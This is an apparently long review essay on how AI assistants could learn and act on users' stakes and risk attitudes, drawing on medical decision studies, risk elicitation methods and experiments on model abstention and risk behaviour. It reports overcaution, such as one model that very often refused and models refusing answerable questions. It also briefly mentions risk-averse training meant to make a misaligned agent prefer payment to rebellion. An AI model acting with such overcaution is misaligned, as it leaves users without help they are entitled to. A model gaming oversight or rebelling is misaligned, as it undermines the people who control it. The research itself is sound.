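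Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of a stroke. Warfarin prevents some of these strokes and aspirin prevents fewer, but both drugs cause severe bleeding in some patients. Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues (2001), in *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, interviewed 61 patients and 63 physicians in Nova Scotia about this trade-off. The patients had heart disease that put them at high risk of atrial fibrillation, but none had developed it or taken warfarin.

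The interviewers said that without treatment, 12 patients in 100 would have a stroke over the next two years and 3 would have a severe bleed. They then fixed warfarin's benefit at eight fewer strokes and varied the number of bleeds, switching between high and low figures until they found the most a person would accept. They used the same method to find the smallest benefit that would justify each drug. The table gives the average answers per 100 patients over two years.

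| Question | Patients | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest strokes warfarin must prevent, if it causes 2 extra bleeds | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Most extra bleeds acceptable, if warfarin prevents 8 strokes | 17.4 | 10.3 |
| Fewest strokes aspirin must prevent, if it causes 0.3 extra bleeds | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Most extra bleeds acceptable, if aspirin prevents 3 strokes | 14.7 | 6.7 |

Only the third difference is small enough to be due to chance. The patients cared more about strokes, relative to bleeds, than the physicians did. The true gap may be larger, because the interviewers asked about no more than 22 extra bleeds, and 57% of patients accepted all 22 in exchange for taking warfarin.

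Dividing the bleeds a group would accept by the strokes prevented gives a rough estimate of how many bleeds the group considers as bad as one stroke. For patients, the estimate was 2.2 in the warfarin question and 4.9 in the aspirin question. For physicians, it was 1.3 and 2.2. The choice of question therefore made about as much difference as the choice of group. The limit of 22 explains part of the difference between questions, and the inconvenience of taking warfarin may also contribute, but an assistant that relied on one such question could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

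The physicians also answered a slightly different question, whether they would recommend the drug. A doctor may feel more responsible for a bleed caused by a prescription than for a stroke caused by the disease, much as Bovens's decision-makers don't want a loss to happen while they are in charge. In a commentary published with the study, Fahey notes that different people interviewed the two groups and that none of the patients had had a stroke or a serious bleed. Patients who have bled on warfarin report a much lower quality of life, so the patients in the study may have tolerated bleeding partly because they didn't know what it is like. But physicians who saw more patients with atrial fibrillation accepted more bleeding, which put them closer to the patients.

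In a later study, *Values and preferences for oral antithrombotic therapy in patients with atrial fibrillation* (2015), Alonso-Coello, Montori and colleagues asked 96 outpatients and 96 physicians how many extra bleeds they would accept from warfarin, compared with aspirin, to prevent three more strokes. The median answer was 10 in both groups, but patients' answers ranged from 0 to 100 and physicians' from 0 to 50. One cluster of patients and physicians would accept fewer than 10 bleeds, and another, made up only of patients, would accept more than 35.

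This spread matters more for an assistant than the difference in averages. Suppose a drug prevents three strokes and causes 20 extra bleeds. A developer that used the patients' own median would advise against it, which would be the wrong advice for everyone in the cluster above 35. Surveying users to find a better average wouldn't help those patients.

How people weigh a stroke against a bleed also depends on how severe the bleed is. *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* describes an experiment in which 152 patients and 164 physicians traded off the benefits and risks of treatments. The two groups again had different preferences. The patients considered a disabling stroke 2.6 times as important as a major bleed outside the skull, but 16 times as important as a lesser bleed that still needed attention. An assistant therefore learns very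 little about the stakes from a user who says "I'm worried about bleeding".

Some patients don't consider death the worst outcome. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a study in which most of the seriously ill patients rated incontinence, dependence on a breathing or feeding tube, and needing care from others as equal to death or worse. It also cites a study in which the treatment orders in patients' medical records matched their stated wishes only 30.2% of the time. Poor record-keeping could explain this low figure without any disagreement about values, but either way many patients were at risk of getting care they didn't want.

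These studies show that people disagree, but not who should decide. A doctor could accept every figure here and still believe that patients underestimate how unpleasant a severe bleed is. Rejecting that view requires both the arguments about authority and evidence that a patient understands the choice.

### Predicting a choice and making it

Psychologists have found that people predict others' choices poorly and don't necessarily act on their predictions. Both findings count against a developer trying to avoid the problem by having thoughtful staff imagine what users would want.

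Chicago Booth Review's *Why We're So Bad at Making Choices for Others* (2023) describes research by Smith and Krajbich that concerns the first weakness. In two experiments, people's own preferences biased their judgement of what someone else would choose. A developer who doesn't mind gelatine may likewise underestimate how much a user minds it.

The second, more surprising weakness is that people's predictions of others' decisions are "relatively unrelated to decisions they make for ...". *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* quotes this finding from Polman and Wu's 2020 meta-analysis of studies of risky choices. In an experiment in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, participants made safer choices for a friend than for themselves when physical safety was involved, although they predicted that the friend would take more risk than they would. In scenarios about relationships, where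 people tend to admire boldness, they chose more risk for the friend. They seem to have chosen what they thought the friend ought to do.

Choosing for others doesn't reliably make people more cautious, either. Polman and Wu found an average difference of only about a tenth of a standard deviation between choices for oneself and for others, though some studies of serious hypothetical decisions found much larger ones. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports four experiments with 1,337 Norwegian employees and managers, including 271 financial advisers who chose between pension investments for themselves or a client. Choices for oneself and for others did not differ consistently. The experiments were too small to detect a difference as slight as Polman and Wu's average, but they make it unlikely that professionals are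 much more cautious when choosing for others.

Wording had a clearer effect. Mayiwar's participants each made the same choice twice, once with the outcomes described as gains and once as losses. In all four experiments, participants, including the advisers, took more risk when the outcomes were described as losses. A user might also react differently to "93% likely to be pork-free" and "a 7% chance of pork", so an assistant should give both figures to find out what the user really thinks.

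A developer's staff could first write down what they expect a particular kind of user to choose, check this with such users, and only then decide what the assistant should do, giving a reason for any rule that departs from the users' choice. If they start by asking what the assistant should do, they may never notice that they have replaced the users' choice with their own.

### Measuring risk attitudes with lotteries

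The third paper in the Rethink Priorities report considers how an AI agent could learn its user's attitude to risk. It compares three sources of information: choices between lotteries, people's descriptions of themselves, and records of what they have done.

Economists often use a multiple price list to measure how much people dislike risk. In a well-known version by Holt and Laury (2002), a person chooses between two lotteries in each of ten rows. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Nearly everyone should start with A and eventually switch to B, and the row where they switch indicates how much they dislike risk. The table shows the middle of the list. Its last column applies Buchak's formula to three risk attitudes described earlier, assuming the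 person values each extra cent equally.

| Row | Chance of higher prize | Average payout of A | Average payout of B | Who switches to B here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | Risk-neutral, r(p) = p |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | Risk-averse, r(p) = p² |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | Near the limit of the reasonable, r(p) = p^2.58 |

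Holt and Laury classified 56–81% of participants as risk-averse, depending on the condition, and 13–29% as risk-neutral. But the list measures risk aversion only coarsely. A single row separates an ordinary dislike of risk from one near Buchak's limit, and a tired or confused participant could easily switch one row too early or too late. The order and range of the rows can also influence where people switch.

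Simpler methods reveal less about a person's attitude to risk. An assistant could show randomly chosen pairs of lotteries one at a time, which is easy to understand, but it would then have to estimate the person's attitude statistically from their answers. Or it could ask for one choice from an ordered set, as Dohmen and colleagues did when they asked Germans to imagine winning €100,000 and choosing how much to invest in an asset that was equally likely to double or halve in two years. A risk-neutral person would invest everything, since each euro grows to €1.25 on average, and a smaller investment suggests more aversion to risk.

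All these methods tend to understate people's caution when the money is imaginary. Holt and Laury's participants avoided risk more when the winnings were real than when they were hypothetical. Larger real prizes made them even more cautious, but larger imaginary ones made little difference. People apparently find it hard to imagine how they will feel when a lot depends on the result. An assistant that asked hypothetical questions during set-up would therefore tend to take too much risk, especially when the stakes were high.

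Different methods also give different results. People appear more risk-averse when selling a lottery than when buying one, and they answer differently when they name a price than when they choose between two options. A developer can't correct for this just by raising or lowering one method's scores, because the methods also rank people differently. The person who looks most cautious on one test may not on the next.

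### Self-reports, track records and risk classes

Rethink Priorities has more confidence in simply asking people how willing they are to take risks, from 0 to 10. Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 Germans this question. The answers were a fairly reliable guide to people's general willingness to take risks, as were facts such as whether they smoked, how many traffic offences they had committed and what job they did. Both also predicted how people behaved in experiments with real payouts. Questions about specific past episodes work less well, because people forget details, remember unusual events best and like to look sensible.

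An assistant that can see a user's real decisions, such as their trades in an investment app, doesn't have to rely on the user's memory. Those decisions resemble the ones the assistant will have to make, and the user had something at stake. But a record of choices doesn't show why someone made them or which alternatives they noticed. A Muslim user who has bought gelatine capsules for years may not mind that they might contain pork, or may never have known.

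The evidence for self-reports is more mixed than the recommendation suggests. Rethink Priorities also quotes a review by Holt and Laury that found little evidence that lottery choices explain people's reported willingness to take real risks. That finding is hard to reconcile with the German results, and its report doesn't do so. General attitudes to risk also miss a lot of variation, since someone who takes risks when driving may be cautious with a pension. Dohmen and colleagues found correlations of about 0.5 between willingness to take risks in areas such as driving, health and money, and a single underlying trait accounted for about 60% of the variation.

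Because the data are so noisy, Rethink Priorities favours sorting users into a few classes over learning a detailed profile of each one. A detailed profile would reflect random variation in a user's answers as well as their real attitudes, and collecting enough answers would be tedious. Instead, the 0-to-10 question would place each user in one of five classes. A travel agent program would get someone who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, someone in the middle three hours before, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour before. It could then adjust to the user's behaviour and feedback, but only within travel, so that a fondness for tight connections wouldn't affect medical advice. Rethink Priorities predicts that such classes may work better than learning alone, but nobody had tested this when the report appeared.

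The scheme could badly misjudge stakes, as could any set of options that runs only from cautious to bold. A motorcyclist who keeps strictly halal might answer 8 and get an assistant that takes little care over gelatine. Birch and colleagues' questionnaire for patients does better because it asks about particular medical errors, but nobody could write such a questionnaire for everything a general assistant discusses.

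For the capsule, the assistant could ask the user directly: "If you couldn't find out any more, would you take a capsule with a 7% chance of containing pork, or go without it?" A single answer would reflect both the user's stakes and their attitude to risk. The question also fits the report's advice that developers who ask about preferences should keep to one subject, avoid false precision and stay close to a real decision. A user who doesn't know what skipping the medicine would do can't answer it well, so the assistant should explain that first.

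### When people accept help they didn't ask for

Knowing what users value doesn't settle how far they want an assistant to act on it. In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) studied this with 305 participants and 23 everyday scenarios in which AI assistants took different degrees of initiative. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous action. In writing about technology, "soft paternalism" usually means steering people while leaving the choice to them, which differs from Feinberg's concern with choices that aren't voluntary. If Mihale-Wilson uses the term in the first sense, people would mostly welcome an unrequested warning that a capsule contains gelatine, but not an assistant that cancelled the prescription.

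*From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) used 272 participants and 23 mundane scenarios, and found that the most common choice was to delegate part of a task. An assistant that finds a gelatine-free brand and asks before ordering it fits that preference. Participants didn't always think fully autonomous actions reduced their autonomy, even when they resisted those actions, so a developer can't assume that users will notice and report every loss of control. However, everyday scenarios reveal little about emergencies, when a user may be glad that the assistant didn't wait.

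### Predicting what a patient would want

Doctors can't ask an unconscious patient what they want, so they usually turn to relatives, who often guess wrong. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* makes the stronger claim that such surrogates are no more reliable than chance. In 2014 Rid and Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, a statistical model that would estimate an incapacitated patient's wishes from those of similar people. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they suggested large surveys of people's circumstances, values and experiences, and of their preferences in hypothetical medical scenarios.

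The model would use traits such as age, education and religion, since these correlate with treatment preferences. The correlations may be weak for some decisions. Devereaux and colleagues found no association between patients' thresholds and their age, sex, income or education, though with 61 patients the study could have missed a modest one. Critics also object that predicting from demographic data ignores the patient's own reasons. A Muslim patient could reasonably resent a model that withheld a medicine because most Muslims in a survey would have refused it.

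Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, a language model fine-tuned on data about one person, such as their social media posts. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* compares it to a "digital psychological twin" and argues that the concerns of its published critics don't rule out developing it. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the proposal and recommends a different use of AI. One reason for doubt is that a model trained on someone's posts learns to predict what they would write. A person who posts about football every day may never have written about feeding tubes, but the model would still produce a fluent answer in that person's style.

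We don't yet know whether a P4 would predict better than a spouse. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review of models that predict how patients will rate their own health after treatment, found that they performed poorly to moderately. The most useful inputs were often patients' answers to an earlier survey, which suggests that asking people in advance is valuable even if a model makes the final prediction. The review also notes that a prediction can't be checked once the patient can't speak. Researchers can test a model on what healthy people say they would want, but illness can change those wishes radically. In studies of end-of-life care cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, most patients' preferences stayed stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably.

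An assistant talking to a conscious user has an easier task, because it can state its guess and let the user correct it. But it may stop asking once it thinks it knows the user. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, notes that talking about end-of-life care may not make partners much better at predicting each other's wishes, though it does make them less likely to say they don't know. An assistant that remembers months of conversation could become overconfident in the same way, so before it orders a capsule based on an old remark about pork, it should check that the remark still holds.

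## Experiments on whether models act on a user's stakes

Finding out what a user fears is useful only if the assistant acts on it. Many experimenters test this without a user. They put a number in the prompt for how bad a wrong answer would be and check whether the model becomes more careful.

### Penalties written into the prompt

The usual test follows Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence threshold. This penalty is L, and it equals 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. A model that is 80% sure of an answer should give it at t = 0.75, where the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, but should say "I don't know" at t = 0.9, where that score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0.

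*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether open models behave this way. The main experiment gave short factual questions to 12 versions of four small models (3 to 8 billion parameters). The prompt stated the threshold and how the test would score an abstention. In some runs, Moon added "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

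| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9, which makes the penalty for a mistake nine times as large, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. The models would have seemed obedient to anyone who looked only at how often they abstained. An abstention rate of 93% left little room for an increase, but four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions also hardly responded to the threshold, with increases of at most 3.4 points.

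A model that follows the rule should never decline a question at one threshold but answer it at a stricter one. Without the extra line, one version did this on 40% of the questions.

The models might have failed because they lacked a good estimate of how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. Some relied partly on their own assessment of the answer instead of the stated probability, which makes the result harder to interpret. Two larger models did respond to a stated probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, but the threshold had almost no effect on how often they answered questions in the ordinary test.

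Small open models are a poor guide to the assistants most people use, and the evidence on larger ones is mixed. By Moon's account, Kalai and colleagues found that four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at 0.75 and 0.9 all four would have scored better by never answering. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded much less to the stakes. They gave 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate science, with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100 for wrong answers. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 per question, while abstaining every time would score 0. The two results may differ because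 of the questions, since a model can be more confident in a worked exam answer than in an obscure fact. The newest of these models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

Large models can also be far too cautious for a stated threshold. Moon cites a finding by Kumaran and colleagues that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. With such a model, the curious user from the capsule case, who would accept an answer that is 70% likely to be right, could miss many useful answers.

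In all these tests, an examiner sets the stakes as a number. A real user says "I can't eat pork", and a model that ignores a 99-point penalty might still respond to that sentence, though perhaps to the wrong features of it, such as its phrasing. In Moon's experiment, two paraphrases of the same rule, at the same threshold, produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Giving permission to abstain, without any threshold, produced 55%. If assistants are this sensitive to wording, two users with the same stakes could get very different levels of caution because one writes more bluntly.

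### Training for one cost or for many

If prompts don't work, a developer can penalize wrong answers during training. In Reinforced Hesitation, a reinforcement learning method from Mohamadi and colleagues, the model receives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, so λ corresponds to L. They first trained a small model on logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. Without a penalty, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ = 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong, because it learned to decline most of the hard puzzles and few of the easy ones. With λ = 20, it declined every puzzle.

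They repeated the experiment with a larger model on difficult mathematics problems. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but abstentions rose from nearly none to 34.4%. The table, calculated from their results, shows how well three of the five models would serve people with different stakes. It gives the average score per question for a person who values a correct answer at 1 and an abstention at 0.

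| Penalty used in training | L = 0.5 | L = 4 | L = 10 | L = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | +0.83 | +0.43 | −0.25 | −10.4 |
| λ = 1 | +0.84 | +0.63 | +0.25 | −5.3 |
| λ = 10 | +0.61 | +0.52 | +0.35 | −2.1 |

Someone whose L is 10 should use the most cautious model, while someone whose L is 4 would do better with a less cautious one. For someone whose L is 99, all three are worse than no assistant, because even the most cautious is right only 95.8% of the time when it answers, and this person needs 99%. Training with a penalty of 99 might fix this, but the puzzle model's collapse at λ = 20 suggests that it might instead produce a model that never answers.

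A single model that adjusts to a penalty stated in the prompt would be far more convenient than separate models. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one by choosing the penalty λ for each problem at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stating it in the prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than the adjustable one. The adjustable model seems to have mostly learned to suit the average penalty. A developer that trained one assistant on feedback from users with very different stakes could get the same result without noticing, because the assistant's caution would look right on average even if it was too careless for some users and too careful for others.

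Separate models avoid this, but the developer has to train and maintain several of them, and a user assigned to the strictest would get its caution about everything, including films. It would be better to choose a model for each question. Mohamadi and colleagues' "cascade" offers a way to do this by putting a question to the most cautious model first and moving on to a bolder one only if the first abstains. On the mathematics problems, a cascade that stopped before the boldest model got 6.9% wrong and left 4.6% unanswered, while the full cascade got 10.0% wrong and left almost nothing unanswered. An assistant could stop the cascade earlier when the user's stakes are high. The researchers used it to save computing and control errors, and didn't test it with users whose stakes differ.

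The adjustable model's failure may reflect how it was trained more than the limits of what is possible. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model to take a risk level, α, as an input. A low α makes training concentrate on the worst responses the model might give, and a high α on a broader range. The model's responses showed "predictable qualitative changes" at four risk levels not used in training. However, setting α is closer to setting a user's attitude to risk than their stakes. It changes how much weight bad outcomes get, but a shared reward still determines which outcomes are bad. If that reward treats pork gelatine as a mere nuisance, a low α will make the assistant more careful about other things, but not about gelatine.

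Moon also tried training, but the results show that a learned threshold can be fragile. A version of OLMo 3 trained at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained at four thresholds mostly answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, both versions answered about 93% of questions at the 0.75 threshold, so a user who wanted strict checking and short replies would have got short replies without the strict checking.

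### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can have an ordinary program account for the stakes instead of the model. The model always produces an answer, a second step estimates the probability that the answer is right, and the program shows the answer only if that probability exceeds L/(1 + L). The program can use a different L for each user and question without retraining.

When Moon tried this on the 12 small models, it worked as intended. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those answers were correct. Moon needed a set of questions with known answers to convert each model's assessment of its own answers into a usable probability, and the method could fail if those questions came from a different dataset from the one being tested. When Moon fitted the probabilities on the trivia collection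 TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, which asks about more and less popular subjects, the filter let through 29% of answers at 0.75 and scored worse than answering no questions would have.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained a separate "selector" to judge answers from Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model. On TriviaQA, across thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector beat a filter based on the model's own confidence, raising the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and reducing the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second dataset, it beat the filter again but scored below always abstaining. They also retrained the answering model in four ways and found no consistent gain, even from rewards that followed the requested threshold.

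A program that takes the user's L as an input is probably the most practical design in these studies, but it still needs a reliable estimate of the probability that an answer is right. An estimate fitted on trivia is a poor guide to whether a data sheet for a capsule is up to date. High stakes also require a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that answers above some cut-off are right at least 99% of the time, a developer would have to check about 300 of them and find no errors. For an L of 4, where 80% accuracy is enough, 14 correct answers in a row would give the same confidence.

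Another approach is to divide the decision into steps. Moon cites work by Wu and colleagues in which frontier models made better choices when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected value separately. An assistant could take these steps privately before replying.

In these tests, the model can only answer or abstain. In practice, the assistant could also look the capsule up, or say that it is 93% sure and let the user decide. These results don't show whether a model that handles abstention badly would also choose badly between a quick search and a warning.

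### Who sets the costs in a benchmark

An assistant usually has to work out how serious an error would be without a stated penalty. UtilityBench, the benchmark by Lei and colleagues that sets how serious an error would be separately for each question, comes closer to this situation. Half of its 15,000 questions come from 17 existing tests in subjects such as medicine, law and programming. The other half have no proper answer, for instance because they rest on a false premise, so the right response is to refuse or ask for clarification.

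Language models were given four questions at a time and picked the one where a failure would have the worst consequences and the one where it would matter least. A statistical model combined these choices into a score for the stakes of each question. Lei and colleagues then had 25 people judge 1,500 of the questions in the same way, and the human and machine rankings had a correlation of 0.71. Agreement rose as they pooled more judgements from either the people or the models. That is reassuring about the average judgement, but pooling removes the differences between individuals that matter when two users disagree.

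Lei and colleagues scored 20 models from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best), penalizing serious mistakes and needless refusals. Each needless refusal carried a penalty of 2. Models that answered more questions correctly did not always score higher. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash only 62%, but Gemini scored 0.82 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.73. Gemini refused 92% of the questions it should have refused, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 62%. Letting models reason at length before answering raised their accuracy by 7 to 18 percentage points, but it also made them attempt more unanswerable questions. Of the four models in this comparison, two scored slightly higher overall and two scored lower.

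Four models were also tested with two additions to the prompt: a simple hint about refusing, and a request to consider the risk of each question before answering. The table shows how much each addition raised the score.

| Model | Refusal hint | Instruction to weigh consequences |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.122 | +0.144 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | +0.105 | +0.004 |
| MiMo V2.5 | +0.127 | +0.103 |
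| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.069 | +0.012 |

Only DeepSeek gained more from thinking about consequences than from the simpler hint, and two models gained almost nothing. This counts against letting the assistant estimate the stakes. Models can rank four errors by severity when they see them side by side, but they are much worse at judging a single question and acting on that judgment.

The benchmark gives each question a fixed penalty for a wrong answer, whoever asks it. Suppose it included the capsule question with a penalty of 4. Since the penalty for a needless refusal is 2, a model should answer if it is at least 40% sure, and one that is 93% sure would lose points, on average, by declining. For the user with an L of 99, however, the threshold is 97%, so declining is correct and the benchmark would penalise an assistant for respecting that user's stakes.

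A version with users in it would not be hard to build. It could present the same question and evidence in messages from three people: one who is merely curious, one who regards gelatine as a nuisance and one who regards pork as a sin. A good assistant would answer the first two at 93% confidence and check or hold back for the third. The test should then have all three ask about a film, and the assistant should give them the same answer. It should also vary how much harm a user suffers from getting no answer, because that affects which models do best. When Lei and colleagues recalculated the scores with other penalties for refusing, the ranking of the models barely changed between 0.5 and 4 but changed substantially from 16 upwards. A patient who urgently needs a medicine may well belong in that upper range.

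### Gambling for oneself and for a person

Other experiments measure how cautious a model is when the outcomes belong to somebody else. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a Rethink Priorities study, tested nine models. The team included Clatterbuck, who had also worked on the earlier report about risk and AI agents. Each model chose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of a larger or smaller number, worth 10 tokens on average. Varying the sure amount gave each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it treats as equal to the gamble. A lower certainty equivalent means a more cautious model. A risk-neutral model scores about 9.5 instead of 10, presumably because the sure amounts are whole numbers and it switches from the gamble to the sure amount somewhere between 9 and 10.

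The tokens belonged to the model itself, to a human or to another AI. When choosing for someone else, the model was told to estimate what they would prefer.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
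| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The first five models were reliably more cautious for a human than for themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol made no distinction, and the three models missing from the table made no meaningful one. When the prompt added that each token was worth $10 to the human, Gemini became more cautious by another 0.67 tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol's caution still didn't change.

Opus 5's extra caution is small and changes its decision only when the sure amount is 8 or 9 tokens. A person who squares probabilities in Buchak's formula would value an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing at 0.25 × 20 = 5 tokens. Such a person would prefer a sure 6 or 7 tokens, but Opus 5 would gamble on their behalf.

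The prompt also never said what the human wanted. A model that became more cautious was applying a general belief about people. That belief is reasonable, since most of Holt and Laury's participants avoided risk, but it is the same for every user. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol's result of 9.50 for a human doesn't show that it would ignore a user who had described their preferences. Testing this would require giving the model two users with different stated attitudes to risk and seeing whether its choices move in opposite directions.

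Opus 5's figures also depend on how the experimenters ask. When Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the question many times and in many forms, the standard deviation of Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 0.31 tokens, compared with less than 0.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus 5 was therefore the least stable of the four, although their text at one point calls it the most stable. Changing whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time moved its answer by 1.46 tokens, more than the 1.12-token difference between its choices for itself and for a human. An assistant that follows a user's preferences should do so however the question is laid out.

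Newer models tend to be more consistent and closer to risk neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues think the two go together because these models increasingly calculate the average payoff, which is the same however the question is worded. A user with ordinary preferences about money might be happy with that. Opus 5 is an exception to the trend, though, and its successor, Opus 5.5, was so averse to risk that it very often refused.

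Some models also became more cautious as the sums grew. In a separate test, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average value, and that average rose from $10 to $10 million. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the average value to avoid the gamble at $10 and about 15% at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from nothing to about 8%. Two older or smaller open models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B, stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at every amount.

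These four models become more careful as more money is at stake, but the test measures the stakes in dollars, not by how much the money matters to anyone. Daniel, who is about to retire, needs €150,000 of his savings to live on. That sum is middling on the test's scale, both for him and for a rich client to whom it would be trivial. Mikaelson and colleagues also point out that their method can't distinguish a dislike of risk from an extra dollar mattering less to someone who already has plenty. A model could therefore appear to have the right attitude to risk for a user while misjudging how much is at stake for them.

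More detailed scenarios come closer to a user's situation. In one, the model manages a pension fund for teachers and chooses between a steady return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were all strongly cautious here, although the last two were close to neutral in most of the other scenarios. Opus 5's explanation was that a poor return would do "realized harm to people with limited capacity to absorb it". A model's explanation may not be its real reason, but the choice at least fits what most people would want from a pension fund. The teachers had not stated their stakes, so the model inferred them from the teachers' situation. This works for pensions because much has been written about them and most pensioners want similar things. For gelatine, the same method would again mean guessing from a user's religion.

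Rewording a scenario also changed models' choices less when the scenario spelled out what a bad result would cause, such as the closure of a bridge. Choices moved by 0.01 to 0.06 on a common scale, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 when the bad result was just a lower number. A user who wants an assistant to take their stakes seriously might therefore do better with "If this contains pork I will have broken my religion's law" than with "be 99% sure", although these experiments tested neither sentence. All the gambles were even bets, so the results give little evidence of how a model handles a 7% chance of something terrible.

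### Teaching an agent whose caution to use

A model could be given a cautious character of its own and still be told to act on the user's preferences. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried something like this for an unrelated reason. They wanted AI agents to be cautious with their own resources, on the theory that a badly aligned agent that dislikes risk would accept a modest payment to cooperate rather than gamble on rebelling. They wrote a short "constitution" describing a risk-averse agent and trained four open models until they behaved as though the text were always in the prompt. The agent should prefer a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, but still take a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

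One trait in the constitution limits this caution to the agent's own resources. Under this training instruction, which expresses the deferential view, an agent acting for a user should go by that user's attitude to risk, even if the user just wants the highest average return.

Dhoot and colleagues tested whether training an agent to be cautious with its own money also made it more cautious with a user's. They measured how often a model picked the option that was best under their target level of risk aversion. If the caution did not spread to the user's money, training should have raised that rate for the agent's own money but not changed it for the user's.

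In the largest Gemma model, the added caution was mostly limited to the agent's own money. The most successful version of the constitution raised the rate of cautious choices from 14% to 91% for the agent's money, but only from 21% to 26% for the user's. In the smaller Gemma model, the caution spread to the user's money, where the rate rose from 23% before training to between 35% and 57% afterwards, depending on the constitution's wording. The two Qwen models are less informative because the training had much less effect on them. Training the largest Gemma model on worked examples of cautious choices, without any constitution, raised the rate for the user's money to 81%. Writing down whose caution to use therefore seems to help, at least in a model large enough to learn the distinction, but the evidence isn't conclusive because the two methods differ in other ways.

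The user in this test had expressed no wishes, so staying near the original rate shows only that the trained agent treated the user's money as it had before, not that it would follow a user's wishes. A proper test of the instruction would have one user ask for safety and another ask for the highest average return. It would also include a user who cares about something other than money. The constitution covers only how much risk to accept for a known good, so an agent that followed it perfectly could still rate a pork capsule as a slight inconvenience.

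### Harms that depend on who is asking

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) introduced U-SafeBench, a benchmark for responses that are safe for the general population but dangerous for a particular group of users. A model passes if it recognises the danger to that group and refuses. The test resembles the capsule case because the right response depends on the user as well as the question.

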